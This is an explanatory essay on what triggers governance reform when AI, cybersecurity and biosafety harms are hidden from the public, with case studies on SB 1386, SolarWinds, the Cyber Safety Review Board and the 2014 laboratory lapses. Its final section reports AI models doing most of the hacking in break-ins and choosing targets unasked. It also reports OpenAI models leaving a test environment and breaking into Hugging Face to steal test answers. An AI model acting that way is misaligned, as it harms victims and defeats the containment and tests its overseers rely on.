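# How governance reform gets triggered when AI harms are invisible to the public

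## Why hidden harms rarely start reform, and how to tell what did

Governance reform is a change in the rules that a company, laboratory or government agency has to follow. Most safety rules come after a disaster or grievance that voters can see. For example, a legislature may act after newspapers name the people who died in a shipwreck. A hidden harm, by contrast, is a harm or danger that the public cannot perceive, or cannot trace to its cause, without specialist knowledge or inside access. Hidden harms are common in artificial intelligence (AI), cybersecurity and biosafety, which is the safe handling of dangerous organisms in laboratories.

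Mengesha notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) that many researchers expect stringent and costly rules to become politically possible only after harmful incidents or near misses (failures that could have caused serious harm but did not). If they are right, a danger that only insiders can see is less likely to lead to such rules, because it may do its damage without producing any incident that the public recognises. Reform would then need another trigger, meaning the event or disclosure that starts a particular change of rules, as distinct from the conditions that made the change possible.

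### The grievance cycle

When an injury leads to a new rule, it usually does so in roughly five steps. People notice that something has hurt them, blame someone, organise, bargain, and win a rule.

The standard account of the early steps comes from the sociology of law. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) traces legal disputes back further than lawyers usually do, to people who have suffered an injury and do not know it. Its example is a population living downwind of a nuclear test site, some of whom have cancer without knowing it. Three steps must happen before any of them ends up in a dispute. The first is naming, when a person recognises that an experience has injured her. The second is blaming, when she attributes the injury to the fault of some person or organisation and believes that something might be done about it. The third is claiming,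 when she asks that person or organisation for a remedy. The claim becomes a dispute if it is refused, or if she takes a delay for a refusal.

Asbestos shows how important naming can be. Shipyard workers who installed insulation used to take for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease and a basis for compensation only when the workers began to see their condition as a problem.

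Felstiner and colleagues hold that only a small fraction of injuries become disputes and that most drop out early, before any court or official could know about them. They suspect that the amount of conflict in a society may depend more on what people perceive as an injury than on any later decision. The article proposes a framework but does not test it. They explain that testing is hard because a researcher who asks shipyard workers about their symptoms will change what the workers notice.

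A lawsuit can require only that someone make a claim, but a new rule usually requires people to organise and bargain as well, and the bargaining can change what they get. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* gives an example in a footnote. Around 1900, workers demanded radical improvements in industrial safety but settled for a system of money compensation because employers would not give way.

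Organising is hard even for people who know exactly what is wrong. According to Mengesha, the benefits of AI safety measures are spread thinly over many people, while the costs fall on the few firms that would have to slow down, narrow what they release or pay for standby capacity. Each beneficiary therefore has a reason to let someone else do the work. Uncertainty makes organising harder still. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate policy, in which players pay into a common fund to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. When the players do not know where the threshold lies, contributions collapse, even among those who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Such uncertainty is normal when a harm is hidden.

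### Where the cycle breaks

When a harm is delayed, people usually fail to name it as a harm. A teenager might talk to a chatbot every night for a year and slowly get worse, with no single day standing out and many other possible explanations by the end. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, told a 2026 conference that harms to children are hard to spot and causation is hard to prove. With social media, whistleblower reports and companies' internal studies had to come out before there was enough evidence to support action. Strait expects chatbots to be harder still, because the conversations are often one-to-one.

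A single terrible case can make a gradual harm visible overnight. On the same panel, Gill Whitehead of Oxford University argued that society has very little tolerance for harm to children, so more incidents will bring more regulation. That seems plausible, but it means that the worst cases will determine what gets regulated, whether or not they are typical. Strait worried that without better data, governments would be left with "horrible cases" and no way to judge how preventable they were.

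People who suffer a statistical harm have trouble blaming anyone for it. Suppose a model that screens job applications passes 40 percent of qualified men and 34 percent of qualified women. Each woman it turns down knows this and minds, but she can't know whether she is one of the few it would have passed if they were men, so she puts the rejection down to bad luck or a weak application. The wrong can be found only by comparing many records, and even someone who had them all would need about a thousand qualified applicants of each sex to have a good (80 percent) chance of telling a gap of that size from noise at the usual 5 percent significance level.

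Concealment is different because the responsible party knows about the harm, holds the evidence and has reasons to keep it private. If a group built a dangerous pathogen with help from a chatbot, the victims would notice their injury at once, but they might well blame the group, or nature. The provider could find evidence of the chatbot's role in its conversation logs, if it had kept them and chose to look. In the fallout example, Felstiner and colleagues likewise wanted researchers to consider whether those responsible for the radiation had manipulated the information.

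Some dangers are obvious to specialists but invisible to the public. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos proved able to find thousands of vulnerabilities in systems the internet depends on. A security engineer can name that danger immediately and has a fair idea who is responsible for fixing it, but a bank's customers cannot see it. The grievance cycle gets through naming and blaming among a small group of professionals, then stalls at organising because there is no crowd of injured people. Yet Bracy reports that governments noticed within weeks, and that President Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity concerns raised by the most advanced AI systems. Concerns can evidently pass from specialists to officials without public anger, a route the grievance cycle leaves out.

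### How problems reach a government's agenda

The most widely used account of that route in political science is John Kingdon's, from his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon drew on the 1972 "garbage can" model of organisations, in which problems, solutions, participants and occasions for a decision exist independently and combine unpredictably. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that he derived from this model three "streams" that flow through a political system at the same time. The problem stream consists of the situations that policymakers have come to regard as needing action. The policy stream consists of the proposals that specialists develop, often over years. The politics stream consists of the public mood, the balance of parties and interests, and whatever else gives officials a motive to act.

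Reform becomes possible when the three streams meet, which Kingdon called a policy window. A recent overview of this research by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describes the window as an often fleeting opportunity to join the streams. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that many windows open, but most close before anyone exploits them. Attention tends to shift to the next problem before anyone can think through options from scratch, so they conclude that a solution may have to exist before the attention comes. This matters a good deal for hidden harms.

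On this account, a hidden harm starts with an almost empty problem stream, because a situation usually becomes a recognised problem through public feedback or major events, and both need a public that notices. The policy stream may be much fuller, since the specialists who can see the danger are often the people who write proposals about it. So we would expect a typical reform of this kind to begin as a draft that goes unused for years, then passes when something else opens a window, perhaps an election or a scandal about a neighbouring subject. This makes it hard to tell what caused the rule.

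Kingdon thought that problems generally need a push, which could come from a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland has done the most to make these "focusing events" something researchers can count. Birkland (2018) argues that Kingdon's original picture was too broad and that later writers have mostly kept only part of it, the sudden and unpredictable event that displaces everything else on the agenda.

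Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event, from the 1990s, has five parts. The event is sudden and relatively rare. People can reasonably define it as harmful, or as revealing the possibility of greater harm in future. The harm falls on a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

Hidden harms fit almost every part of this definition poorly. A delayed harm is not sudden, and a statistical one is scattered over people who have never met. Some insiders learn of a concealed failure long before voters do, which gives them time to prepare their account of it. Where only specialists understand the danger, the public has no basis for calling the event harmful until someone it trusts does so. A near miss or a staged test that hurts nobody could still qualify under the phrase about greater harm in future, provided everyone learns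 of it at once.

An official might watch researchers break into a system in a closed room and come out alarmed. She has had the kind of experience that can push a problem onto the agenda under Kingdon's broad definition, but Birkland's narrower one excludes it as a focusing event because the public doesn't know about it. If closed-room briefings regularly lead to rules, the narrow definition leaves out a large part of how hidden harms are addressed.

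Events that meet the definition still differ in their political effects. Birkland's *After Disaster* compared the political results of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and found both successes and failures. Part of the difference lay in who was already organised when the event happened. Earthquake policy had an established community of scientists and engineers with proposals ready, while hurricane policy had no comparable group, although hurricanes are hardly less destructive. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article on focusing events, likewise says that their effects vary over time and between policy fields. Simon MacDougall, a privacy executive on the panel that Bracy covered, said from experience that the biggest event does not always drive new regulation and that timing, public pressure and media reaction also matter. All of this counts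 against ranking triggers by how alarming they are. It also gives some hope to people seeking reform over hidden harms, because the one advantage they often have is an organised group of specialists.

The third theory concerns how legislators find out that something is wrong. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) answered a common complaint that the US Congress neglected to supervise federal agencies. It distinguished two methods. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of agency activity on its own initiative, looking for violations. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and then responds when they do. The paper argued that critics had looked for patrols, found few, and overlooked the alarms. Legislators have good reasons to prefer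 alarms. Patrols spend time on violations that bother nobody and, because their samples are small, miss most of the violations that do bother someone. Alarms leave the searching to others and let legislators take credit for helping people who are actually upset. According to Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016), fire-alarm oversight comes when something has gone really wrong in the executive branch.

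The theory is about Congress and its agencies, but extending it to governments and private companies seems fair. Extended this way, it implies that hidden harms will get little oversight. Fire-alarm oversight depends on naming, because someone close to a harm has to recognize it before they can complain. When a harm is hidden, nobody complains, and a legislator who went on patrol anyway would be spending time on a problem that no voter would thank her for addressing.

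This suggests two remedies. The first is to fund patrols that look for harm, despite the poor political return. Felstiner and colleagues mention house buyers with unfair loan contracts, whom a researcher could identify by reading the loan documents, without waiting for complaints. The second is to make alarms available to the people who can detect the harm, usually employees and outside investigators. How much a legislature hears depends heavily on how hard it is to raise an alarm, which the legislature itself decides when it writes the law.

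### Five substitutes for a visible disaster

The triggers that can start reform of a hidden harm fall into five kinds.

- An incident report is an account, by the organisation concerned, its victim or an investigator, of a failure that has happened, such as the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
- A demonstration is a deliberate test showing that a harm is possible before anyone has suffered it.
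- A whistleblower is an insider who passes on information that the organisation would rather keep to itself.
- An expert warning is a statement by specialists that a danger exists, without an incident to point to.
- An audit is a systematic outside check of a system or organisation against a stated standard, and inspections and test purchases, in which an investigator poses as a customer, work in much the same way.

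Audits are patrols, and whistleblowers are clearly fire alarms. The others are harder to classify. A researcher who stages a demonstration patrols to find the problem and then has to raise the alarm herself.

### Scoring what changed

"It led to reform" can refer to results as different as a speech expressing concern and a prison sentence. A scale from 0 to 5 rates each case by how binding the result was.

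| Score | Outcome | What would count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | Officials take no step that anyone can point to |
| 1 | Official attention | A hearing, an inquiry, a bill that does not pass |
| 2 | Voluntary commitment | A pledge or company policy without legal force |
| 3 | Rule binding government or those it funds | An order to agencies, a condition on research grants |
| 4 | Rule binding private parties | A statute or regulation that companies must obey |
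| 5 | Such a rule enforced | A fine, prosecution or lost licence under a rule of level 4 |

The scale is ordinal, so a 4 is not twice a 2. It also doesn't measure how good a rule is. A level 4 statute may require only an annual form, while a level 3 condition on grants can reach most of a field whose laboratories depend on public funding. An executive order that instructs only federal agencies scores 3 regardless of how much press it gets. Much of the research on focusing events is about agendas, and getting an issue onto an agenda is level 1.

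### Four tests of causation

When a rule follows a trigger, the trigger may have caused it, sped it up, or made no difference. Four tests help tell these apart, but none is enough alone.

Timing is the easiest test to apply. If officials committed to a rule before they learned of its supposed trigger, something else started it. The relevant date is when the people drafting the rule found out, which with hidden harms can be months before the newspapers did. Passing the test is weak evidence of cause. The executive order that followed Claude Mythos within weeks passes easily, but that alone shows only that the model could have been the reason.

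A second kind of evidence is what the drafters wrote and said. Statute preambles, committee reports and sponsors' speeches may cite the trigger. These citations deserve some suspicion, because a politician who has wanted a bill for years may attach it to this month's scandal. The lack of a citation is also weak evidence, because officials who acted on a classified briefing or an embarrassing leak have good reason not to mention it.

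It also matters whether a draft of the reform existed before the trigger. If Kingdon is right, one usually did, so finding one does not rule out that the trigger mattered. The trigger cannot have produced the idea, but it may have gotten the draft passed, or passed sooner, or passed in a stronger form. Sometimes one can compare the text from before and after the trigger, and the new clauses are then the best candidates for something it caused.

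The hardest and most informative test is to compare the case with similar places or cases that had no trigger. If one state passes a law after a leak, and a neighbour with the same industry but no leak passes a similar law in the same year, the leak probably did not matter much. Good comparisons are scarce, especially for AI, because news of a disclosure in San Francisco reaches Brussels the same day, so no neighbour is unaffected. Often the best substitute is to find an earlier disclosure of the same sort that did not lead to reform and examine carefully what was different the second time.

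### Counting the failures

Histories of reform tend to list successes, such as a leak that led to a statute or an experiment that frightened a president. Choosing cases because they ended in reform, which statisticians call selection on the outcome, can make an ineffective trigger look powerful.

Looking only at successful reforms can't show whether whistleblowers make reform more likely. Suppose a historian collects ten famous reforms of hidden harms and finds that nine involved a whistleblower. Suppose also that there were 330 such harms in all, and that 300 of them had a whistleblower. Nine of those 300 led to a rule (3 percent), as did one of the 30 without a whistleblower (3.3 percent). In this invented example, reform was about as likely without a whistleblower as with one, even though nine of the ten reforms had one. To tell whether whistleblowers made a difference, the historian would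 need to compare the rates of reform with and without them, which means also counting the harms that never led to a rule.

Felstiner and colleagues criticized their own field on the same grounds. They wrote that a theory of disputes that looked only at the cases reaching institutions would be like a theory of politics based on voting patterns when most people do not vote. Cairney and Zahariadis's remark that most policy windows close unused supports the same objection, because the unused windows are seldom written about. So the count should include a leak that led to one hearing and nothing more, scored 1, and a warning that officials filed and forgot, scored 0.

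Even a careful count will miss some failures, because a company that has a near miss and tells nobody leaves no trace for a historian to find. For a few harms, researchers can estimate how many cases are hidden. In an example from Felstiner and colleagues, if scientists know from other evidence that 30 percent of an exposed population will develop cancer, and only 10 percent know that they are ill, then about 20 percent are ill without knowing it. Researchers can study that group without identifying each member. This method requires an independent estimate of the true rate, and no comparable estimate exists for near misses inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Any success rate for triggers at those companies therefore covers only the ones that became visible.

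## Incident reports in cybersecurity and biosafety

An incident has to go through five steps before it leads to a rule. Someone detects the failure, and someone who knows about it decides to tell an outsider. Officials then investigate and recommend changes. Finally, a legislature or agency makes one of the recommendations binding. The process can stall at any step, and in cybersecurity many failures are never reported.

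Data theft is hard to detect because a thief who copies data leaves the original where it was. If a company has to report only the breaches it discovers, it can avoid reporting by never looking. The Investment Company Institute (2002), which represents American mutual funds, rightly pointed out this incentive in a letter lobbying against a California bill.

Organisations that do find a breach often keep it to themselves. The same letter cited a survey of computer security staff, mostly at large companies and government agencies. Ninety percent had found a breach in the previous year, and 34 percent had reported intrusions to law enforcement. In the survey a year earlier, those who did not report intrusions said they worried about bad publicity and about competitors using the incident against them.

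An investigation may never start, or investigators may lack the power to demand documents. Their recommendations aren't binding until someone with legal authority adopts them, and by then officials may be busy with other issues.

### The California payroll breach

On 5 April 2002, intruders broke into a California state payroll database at the Teale Data Center that held the names, Social Security numbers and payroll deductions of about 265,000 state employees (some early reports gave 260,000). The state discovered the intrusion on 7 May. According to the Associated Press' *Hearing Set on Cracked California State Computer System* (2002), the state controller's office shut off the affected computers and told a police task force the same day. The task force advised against notifying the public because that would hamper the criminal investigation. Employees learned of the intrusion about two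 weeks later, on 21 or 24 May depending on the source. *Hackers May Have Hit 265,000 State Workers* (Stanton, 2002) reported that investigators found few of the required security procedures in use.

None of the victims could have noticed this harm unaided, but it was unusual because of who they were. The Los Angeles Times' *Hackers Break Into State Personnel Computers* quoted a sheriff who called Governor Gray Davis a potential victim, and all 120 members of the state legislature were also in the database.

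In September 2002, Governor Gray Davis of California signed SB 1386, the first US state law to require breach notices. State agencies and anyone doing business in California must tell residents when an unauthorised person has acquired their unencrypted personal information. The link between the law and the events before it is less clear than the timing suggests.

Senator Steve Peace introduced SB 1386 before the breach, but its notice requirement seems to date from after it, so the breach could have prompted the requirement. According to the legislative history in Plural Policy's *SB 1386* (2002), Peace introduced the bill on 12 February and the Senate passed it 32–0 on 11 April, almost a month before anyone found the intrusion. But California legislators can empty a bill and put new text in it, which they call "gut and amend". In a talk printed in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Security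 Breach Notification Six Years Later* (2009), Joseph Simitian, a first-term member of the Assembly in 2002, said that Peace held a hearing on the breach in early June, disliked what he heard, and proposed to gut one of his own bills to deal with it. The Assembly received an amended SB 1386 on 6 June, and by 14 June the mutual funds were protesting against its notice requirement.

The breach notification requirement had been drafted six weeks before the intrusion, though. In February, Simitian was drafting AB 2297, a modest bill to make websites post privacy policies and obey them. Less than 48 hours before the deadline for new bills, he asked two lawyers whether he should add anything. Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested a duty to notify people after a security breach, but admitted it was a long shot. The other lawyer, Chris Kelly, thought it would at least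 make a good bargaining chip. Simitian had already considered the idea and dropped it as too ambitious, but he put it in, expecting to trade it away.

In his talk, Simitian recalled AB 2297's first big vote, a narrow win in the Assembly, as coming just before his luck turned. But the Office of Assemblyman Joe Simitian (2002) announced the result on 31 May, a week after newspapers reported the breach. The count was 42–28, or 41–26 according to Insurance Journal (2002), and the bill needed 41 votes to pass. The vote wasn't a clean test of the notice clause, since business groups were also fighting the bill's privacy-policy rules, but a week of news about members' own stolen data had evidently not been enough to win over the Assembly.

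By the end of August the Assembly had passed SB 1386 by 78–0 and the Senate had agreed by 39–0. Over the summer, Simitian and Peace had separated breach notice from the privacy-policy rules and put it into twin bills, SB 1386 and AB 700, with each man as principal co-author of the other's bill. Peace also chaired the Senate's budget committee, which may have helped. The new bills covered state agencies as well as companies, and Simitian recalled that many Republicans welcomed the chance to scold the state bureaucracy. Industry won concessions too, including an exemption for encrypted data and cheaper forms of notice where individual letters would cost more than $250,000. Simitian still thought it was of "immeasurable help" that every legislator had just received a late notice of a breach.

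The findings at the start of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002) never mention the payroll database breach. They discuss identity theft in general, citing 1,932 cases reported to the Los Angeles County Sheriff in 2000, more than double the previous year. The operative text is better evidence of the breach's influence. AB 2297 had been aimed at organisations that collect information online, while the first new section of SB 1386 deals with state agencies, one of which had just lost its employees' data. An opponent, a lobbyist for the insurers, also told Insurance Journal that the hacking had brought the issue home to legislators, though he added that AB 2297 would not have prevented it.

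Other states, which also had identity thieves and databases, provide a rough comparison. None had suffered a breach that put its whole legislature among the victims, and they did not act until 2005. Roll Call's *What's a Data Breach?* (2015) counts 22 new state laws in 2005 and traces many of them to ChoicePoint, a data broker that had been tricked into selling consumer records to criminals. According to InformationWeek's *Law Requires ChoicePoint To Disclose Fraud*, the company learned of the fraud in October 2004, and some 35,000 Californians learned of it the following February because SB 1386 required ChoicePoint to write to them. At least 145,000 people were affected nationwide. California's law had thus produced the incident report that prompted many of the others, and by 2015, 47 states had such a law.

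The breach probably turned the notice requirement from a bargaining chip into law years earlier than would otherwise have happened, though the idea did not come from the breach and passage also took two determined legislators. Identity theft was rising so fast that some state would surely have passed a notice law before long. SB 1386 scored 4 on the outcome scale when it passed, because it bound private companies. It reached 5 in 2014, when California's attorney general obtained $150,000 from the health insurer Kaiser for notifying people too slowly.

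The act would not necessarily have brought the payroll victims their letters any sooner. It lets police delay a notice that would impede an investigation, which is what the task force had advised. It also set no deadline in days. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was still weighing a 45-day limit in *AB 1035* (2019), and a 2025 analysis for the California Legislature argued for 30 days.

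### SolarWinds and the order of May 2021

The SolarWinds intrusion was much larger but led to a weaker kind of rule. In December 2020 the security company FireEye disclosed that hackers had broken into its network. FireEye found the breach after noticing an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account. A few days later it said the hackers had come in through a software update from SolarWinds, a supplier of network management tools. SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed the tainted update, and the White House later said the hackers had gone on to break into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The US government blamed Russian intelligence.

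The public had little to see, because nothing stopped working and the stolen material was mostly government correspondence and intelligence. If FireEye had cleaned up its own network without telling anyone, the espionage could have gone on for months. No general federal law at the time required FireEye to report the intrusion. Congress passed a reporting law, known as CIRCIA, in 2022.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021, five days after a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline. The White House's *President Signs Executive Order Charting New Course to Improve the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021) listed the SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange and Colonial Pipeline attacks as reasons for it. People queuing for petrol that week could easily have taken the order as a response to the pipeline attack alone.

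Biden's 2021 executive order on cybersecurity can't have been mainly a response to the Colonial Pipeline attack. In The Hill's *Biden signs executive order to improve federal cybersecurity*, a senior official said the order had been in the works since early in the administration, which places the drafting after the SolarWinds disclosure and well before the pipeline attack. The order was also aimed at federal networks and the companies that sell software to the government, according to The Record's *How Biden's new executive order plans to prevent another SolarWinds attack*, so a privately owned pipeline was largely beyond its reach. The White House conceded that dealing with such attacks might take new legislation.

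The clearest evidence is in the text of the order, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2021). Section 4 addresses tampering with commercial software before it reaches the buyer, which is how the SolarWinds intruders got in. Section 5 creates a Cyber Safety Review Board, whose first job is to review the events that led the government to set up an emergency coordination group in December 2020, namely the SolarWinds intrusion. The pipeline shutdown probably gave the signing a larger audience and may have hurried the last few days of work, but it is hard to find anything else that it changed.

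Most of the ideas in the executive order that followed the SolarWinds hack were older than the hack. Cybersecurity specialists had wanted a board modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, for decades. Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, was standard advice long before the order gave agencies 180 days to adopt it. In 2015, the government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. Officials responded with a 30-day "sprint" to tighten security, but six years later the government was still telling agencies to adopt the same basic measures. SolarWinds therefore seems to have led to broader and more detailed requirements than the 2015 disclosure did. A new administration looking for an early project may also have contributed, though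 there is no way to test this.

The order scores 3. It bound federal agencies directly and was meant to reach their suppliers through contracts. The contract route was slow. Officials had to recommend contract wording, including a three-day limit for reporting the most severe incidents, to the council that writes federal purchasing rules, which then had to review it and ask for public comment. The council published its proposed reporting rule in October 2023, almost two and a half years after the order was signed.

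### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The board never carried out its first assignment, a review of SolarWinds. ProPublica found that when the board started work in early 2022, the Department of Homeland Security told it instead to study a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. Robert Silvers, the department official who chaired the board, said that others had already studied SolarWinds closely and that there was more to learn elsewhere.

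The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in a draft report that the board do the review the president had ordered. The department objected that this would duplicate earlier work, and the auditors gave way. They marked the task "fully implemented" based on the Log4j report, which mentions SolarWinds once outside its footnotes, and a secret review by the National Security Council, which the auditors had not read.

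Senator Ron Wyden argued that a proper review of the SolarWinds hack might have prevented the next big intrusion, in 2023, because it would have exposed weak security at Microsoft, including a flaw the SolarWinds hackers had used. The department replied that the two attacks were quite different. Wyden has a point, because in both attacks the intruders forged the digital tokens that prove a user has signed in, so a careful study of the first might have directed attention to the right area. The department has a point too, because the intruders in 2020 forged the tokens with keys taken from customers' own servers, while those in 2023 used a key belonging to Microsoft.

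The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes that second attack. In May and June 2023 a group linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to Beijing. It downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The State Department's security staff detected the intrusion on 15 and 16 June, before Microsoft had noticed it. They had written an alert, called "Big Yellow Taxi", that monitored a log of who opened which mailboxes. Microsoft supplied that log only to customers who paid for a premium licence. The alert had given false alarms before, and the activity it flagged could have passed for normal, so a more tired analyst might have ignored it.

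The secretary of homeland security asked the board to investigate that August. The board could not compel testimony, had no full-time staff, and relied on 15 unpaid members, eight from government and seven from industry. Microsoft cooperated anyway. In September 2023 it had published an explanation of how the intruders probably got the key. It admitted to the board in November that the explanation was inaccurate, but only in March 2024, shortly before the investigation ended, did the board's repeated questions lead it to publish a correction. Microsoft still did not know how the intruders had stolen the key.

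In its April 2024 report, the board called the intrusion preventable, blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors, and described Microsoft's security culture as inadequate. It recommended that Microsoft's chief executive publish a plan with dates, that the company consider pausing new features until security improved, and that all cloud companies provide basic logs for free.

Microsoft said it would carry out every recommendation, and in May 2024 it tied part of its senior executives' pay to security goals. Some of the changes were already under way. In July 2023, before the board had the case, Microsoft agreed to give customers more logs at no extra cost, and that November it launched its Secure Future Initiative. *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024), written by a member of the board, presents the initiative as part of Microsoft's broader response. The intrusion and pressure from officials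 and customers must have prompted those earlier steps. The board can more plausibly be credited with Microsoft's corrected explanation, the link between executive pay and security, and a promise that was now public and specific.

The board had no regulatory powers, as CRN's *Microsoft Slammed By U.S. Board Over Cloud Email Breach* noted, so it could get no more than the promise. The case scores 2. It led to a congressional hearing, at which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained that the board included employees of his competitors and warned that other companies might be less cooperative. The government updated its security programme for cloud services in July 2024, as the board had recommended, but the update fails the timing test because the White House had published a draft of it in October 2023, under a 2022 statute.

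Silvers also credited the board's earlier reports with new federal rules on mobile phone accounts. Those rules do bind private companies, but the Federal Communications Commission proposed them in 2021, before the board first met, so the board's work can at most have contributed to them.

The board lasted less than three years. Homeland Security drafted a bill in 2023 to give it permanent status, staff and limited subpoena powers, but as of mid-2024 nobody in Congress had introduced it. On 20 January 2025, the first day of the second Trump administration, the department ended all memberships of its advisory committees. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the board was then investigating the hacking of nine American telecommunications companies by another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon. That investigation stopped at the third step, for reasons unrelated to telecommunications. In March the department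 ended its discretionary committees altogether, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* (2025).

Members of Congress have since tried to create a replacement. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, covered a proposal by Senator Ed Markey in September 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported a second proposal two months later, during a series of technology outages that were obvious to ordinary users. Both efforts score 1 so far.

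### The laboratory lapses of 2014 and the funding pause

In one biosafety case, reports of small failures led to a striking change of policy within months. In early June 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, moved anthrax bacteria to less secure laboratories, believing they had killed the bacteria. On 13 June a scientist found bacteria growing on a plate that should have been sterile. The agency announced on 19 June that about 75 employees might have had contact with live anthrax, but none of them fell ill.

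On 1 July workers clearing out a government laboratory near Washington found six vials of smallpox, apparently from the 1950s, in a cold room. Two still contained live virus. On 11 July the CDC disclosed that one of its influenza laboratories had contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1, a deadly bird flu, and shipped it to poultry researchers at the Department of Agriculture. The researchers had told the CDC laboratory in May, but the CDC's director did not hear until July, so the report was stuck for weeks at the second step, inside the organisation that needed to act on it.

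Outsiders learned of all three lapses because the government announced them. The CDC closed the two laboratories concerned and stopped shipments from its high-security laboratories, and the House held a hearing on 16 July. On 17 October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals, and asked researchers already doing such work to pause voluntarily. These experiments are called gain-of-function research because they give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The New York Times later reported that the pause had halted 21 projects and that the National Institutes of Health eventually exempted ten of them.

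The laboratory lapses only partly explain why the government stopped funding a line of flu research. The timing fits, and the White House opened its announcement by referring to recent biosafety incidents at federal laboratories. But none of the three lapses involved gain-of-function research. One team had failed to kill a bacterium, another had contaminated a sample, and someone had forgotten some vials decades earlier. A government reacting only to those failures would have ordered better inventories and training, as this one also did, but would have had no particular reason to stop funding the flu research.

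That part came from an older argument that began in 2011, when two laboratories made H5N1 transmissible between ferrets. The argument had already led to a year-long voluntary halt by flu researchers, a 2012 federal policy on research that could be misused, and a 2013 procedure for reviewing certain H5N1 proposals before funding them. Officials therefore had a defined category of worrying research and some experience controlling it through grants. On 14 July 2014, three days after the H5N1 disclosure, a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group cited the three lapses and asked for a halt to the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had properly assessed the risks. Three months later the government announced a pause and a risk assessment.

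The pause seems to have required both the flu dispute and the laboratory lapses. The dispute alone had produced review rules in 2013, but those rules allowed the experiments to continue. By 2014 the matter was getting fairly little attention in government, and the federal advisory board on such research had not met for almost two years. In an earlier case without such a dispute, Texas A&M University failed to report a researcher's infection in 2006. The CDC suspended the university's work on dangerous pathogens and the university paid a $1 million penalty, but no limit on gain-of-function research followed. The flu dispute determined which research the government would pause, and the lapses largely determined when. The lapses also weakened the usual defence of the research, that the best laboratories could do it safely. Two cases are weak evidence for this explanation, and new flu experiments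 published in June 2014 had also annoyed the critics.

The pause scores 3 because it applied only to government-funded work. It lasted just over three years, while consultants assessed the risks and the advisory board debated what should replace it. In January 2017 the White House told agencies what a review system should include, and on 19 December the Department of Health and Human Services adopted one and lifted the pause. Under the 2017 framework, a department committee reviews proposals expected to create or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens before they are funded. Among other things, the committee asks whether the benefits justify the risks and whether a safer method would answer the same question.

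This too scores 3, but the rule was less strict than the pause because it replaced a general stop with case-by-case permission. A company doing the same research with its own money did not need permission. In 2019 the journal Science reported that the committee had approved new work by the two laboratories whose experiments had started the dispute.

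## AI incident disclosures in 2025 and 2026

Between November 2025 and July 2026, companies and investigators disclosed four sets of break-ins in which AI systems did most or all of the hacking. American officials held a single hearing on one and took no visible action on two others. They responded to the last, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, with letters, a state hearing and a subpoena. The cases are similar enough, and close enough in time, that comparing them gives some idea of why the responses differed.

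### Four disclosures in nine months

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group, which it labelled GTG-1002, had used its Claude models to break into several organisations. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), an essay that compares the four cases, Claude did about 80 to 90 percent of the work. The story reached the front pages, but the urgency was gone within a month. Congress held a hearing, though its agenda also covered quantum and cloud computing. No rule changed, so the case scores 1 on the outcome scale.

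Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and elections authorities. This was by far the most damaging of the four cases. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, including taxpayers' finances and the files of domestic violence victims. In May, the industrial security company Dragos reported that the attacker had also entered a city water utility, where Claude identified the systems that run physical equipment as a target without being asked. Anthropic never published a dedicated alert about the case, as it had for GTG-1002, and the details came from less well-known security companies. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* calls the case wildly under-reported and finds little or no policy reaction. The case scores 0, but the score covers only the American response, and the victims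 were abroad.

On 1 July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported on a ransomware attacker it called JadePuffer. Sysdig believed this was the first documented case of an AI agent running an attacker's operation from start to finish. Hardly anyone outside specialist security outlets noticed, and most people who work on AI policy missed it. This case also scores 0.

The last case became public in two stages. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not yet know whose model it was, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. It called this "an unprecedented cyber incident". OpenAI had connected its models with the intrusion only the day before. Because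 Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in, OpenAI could have concealed only its own role.

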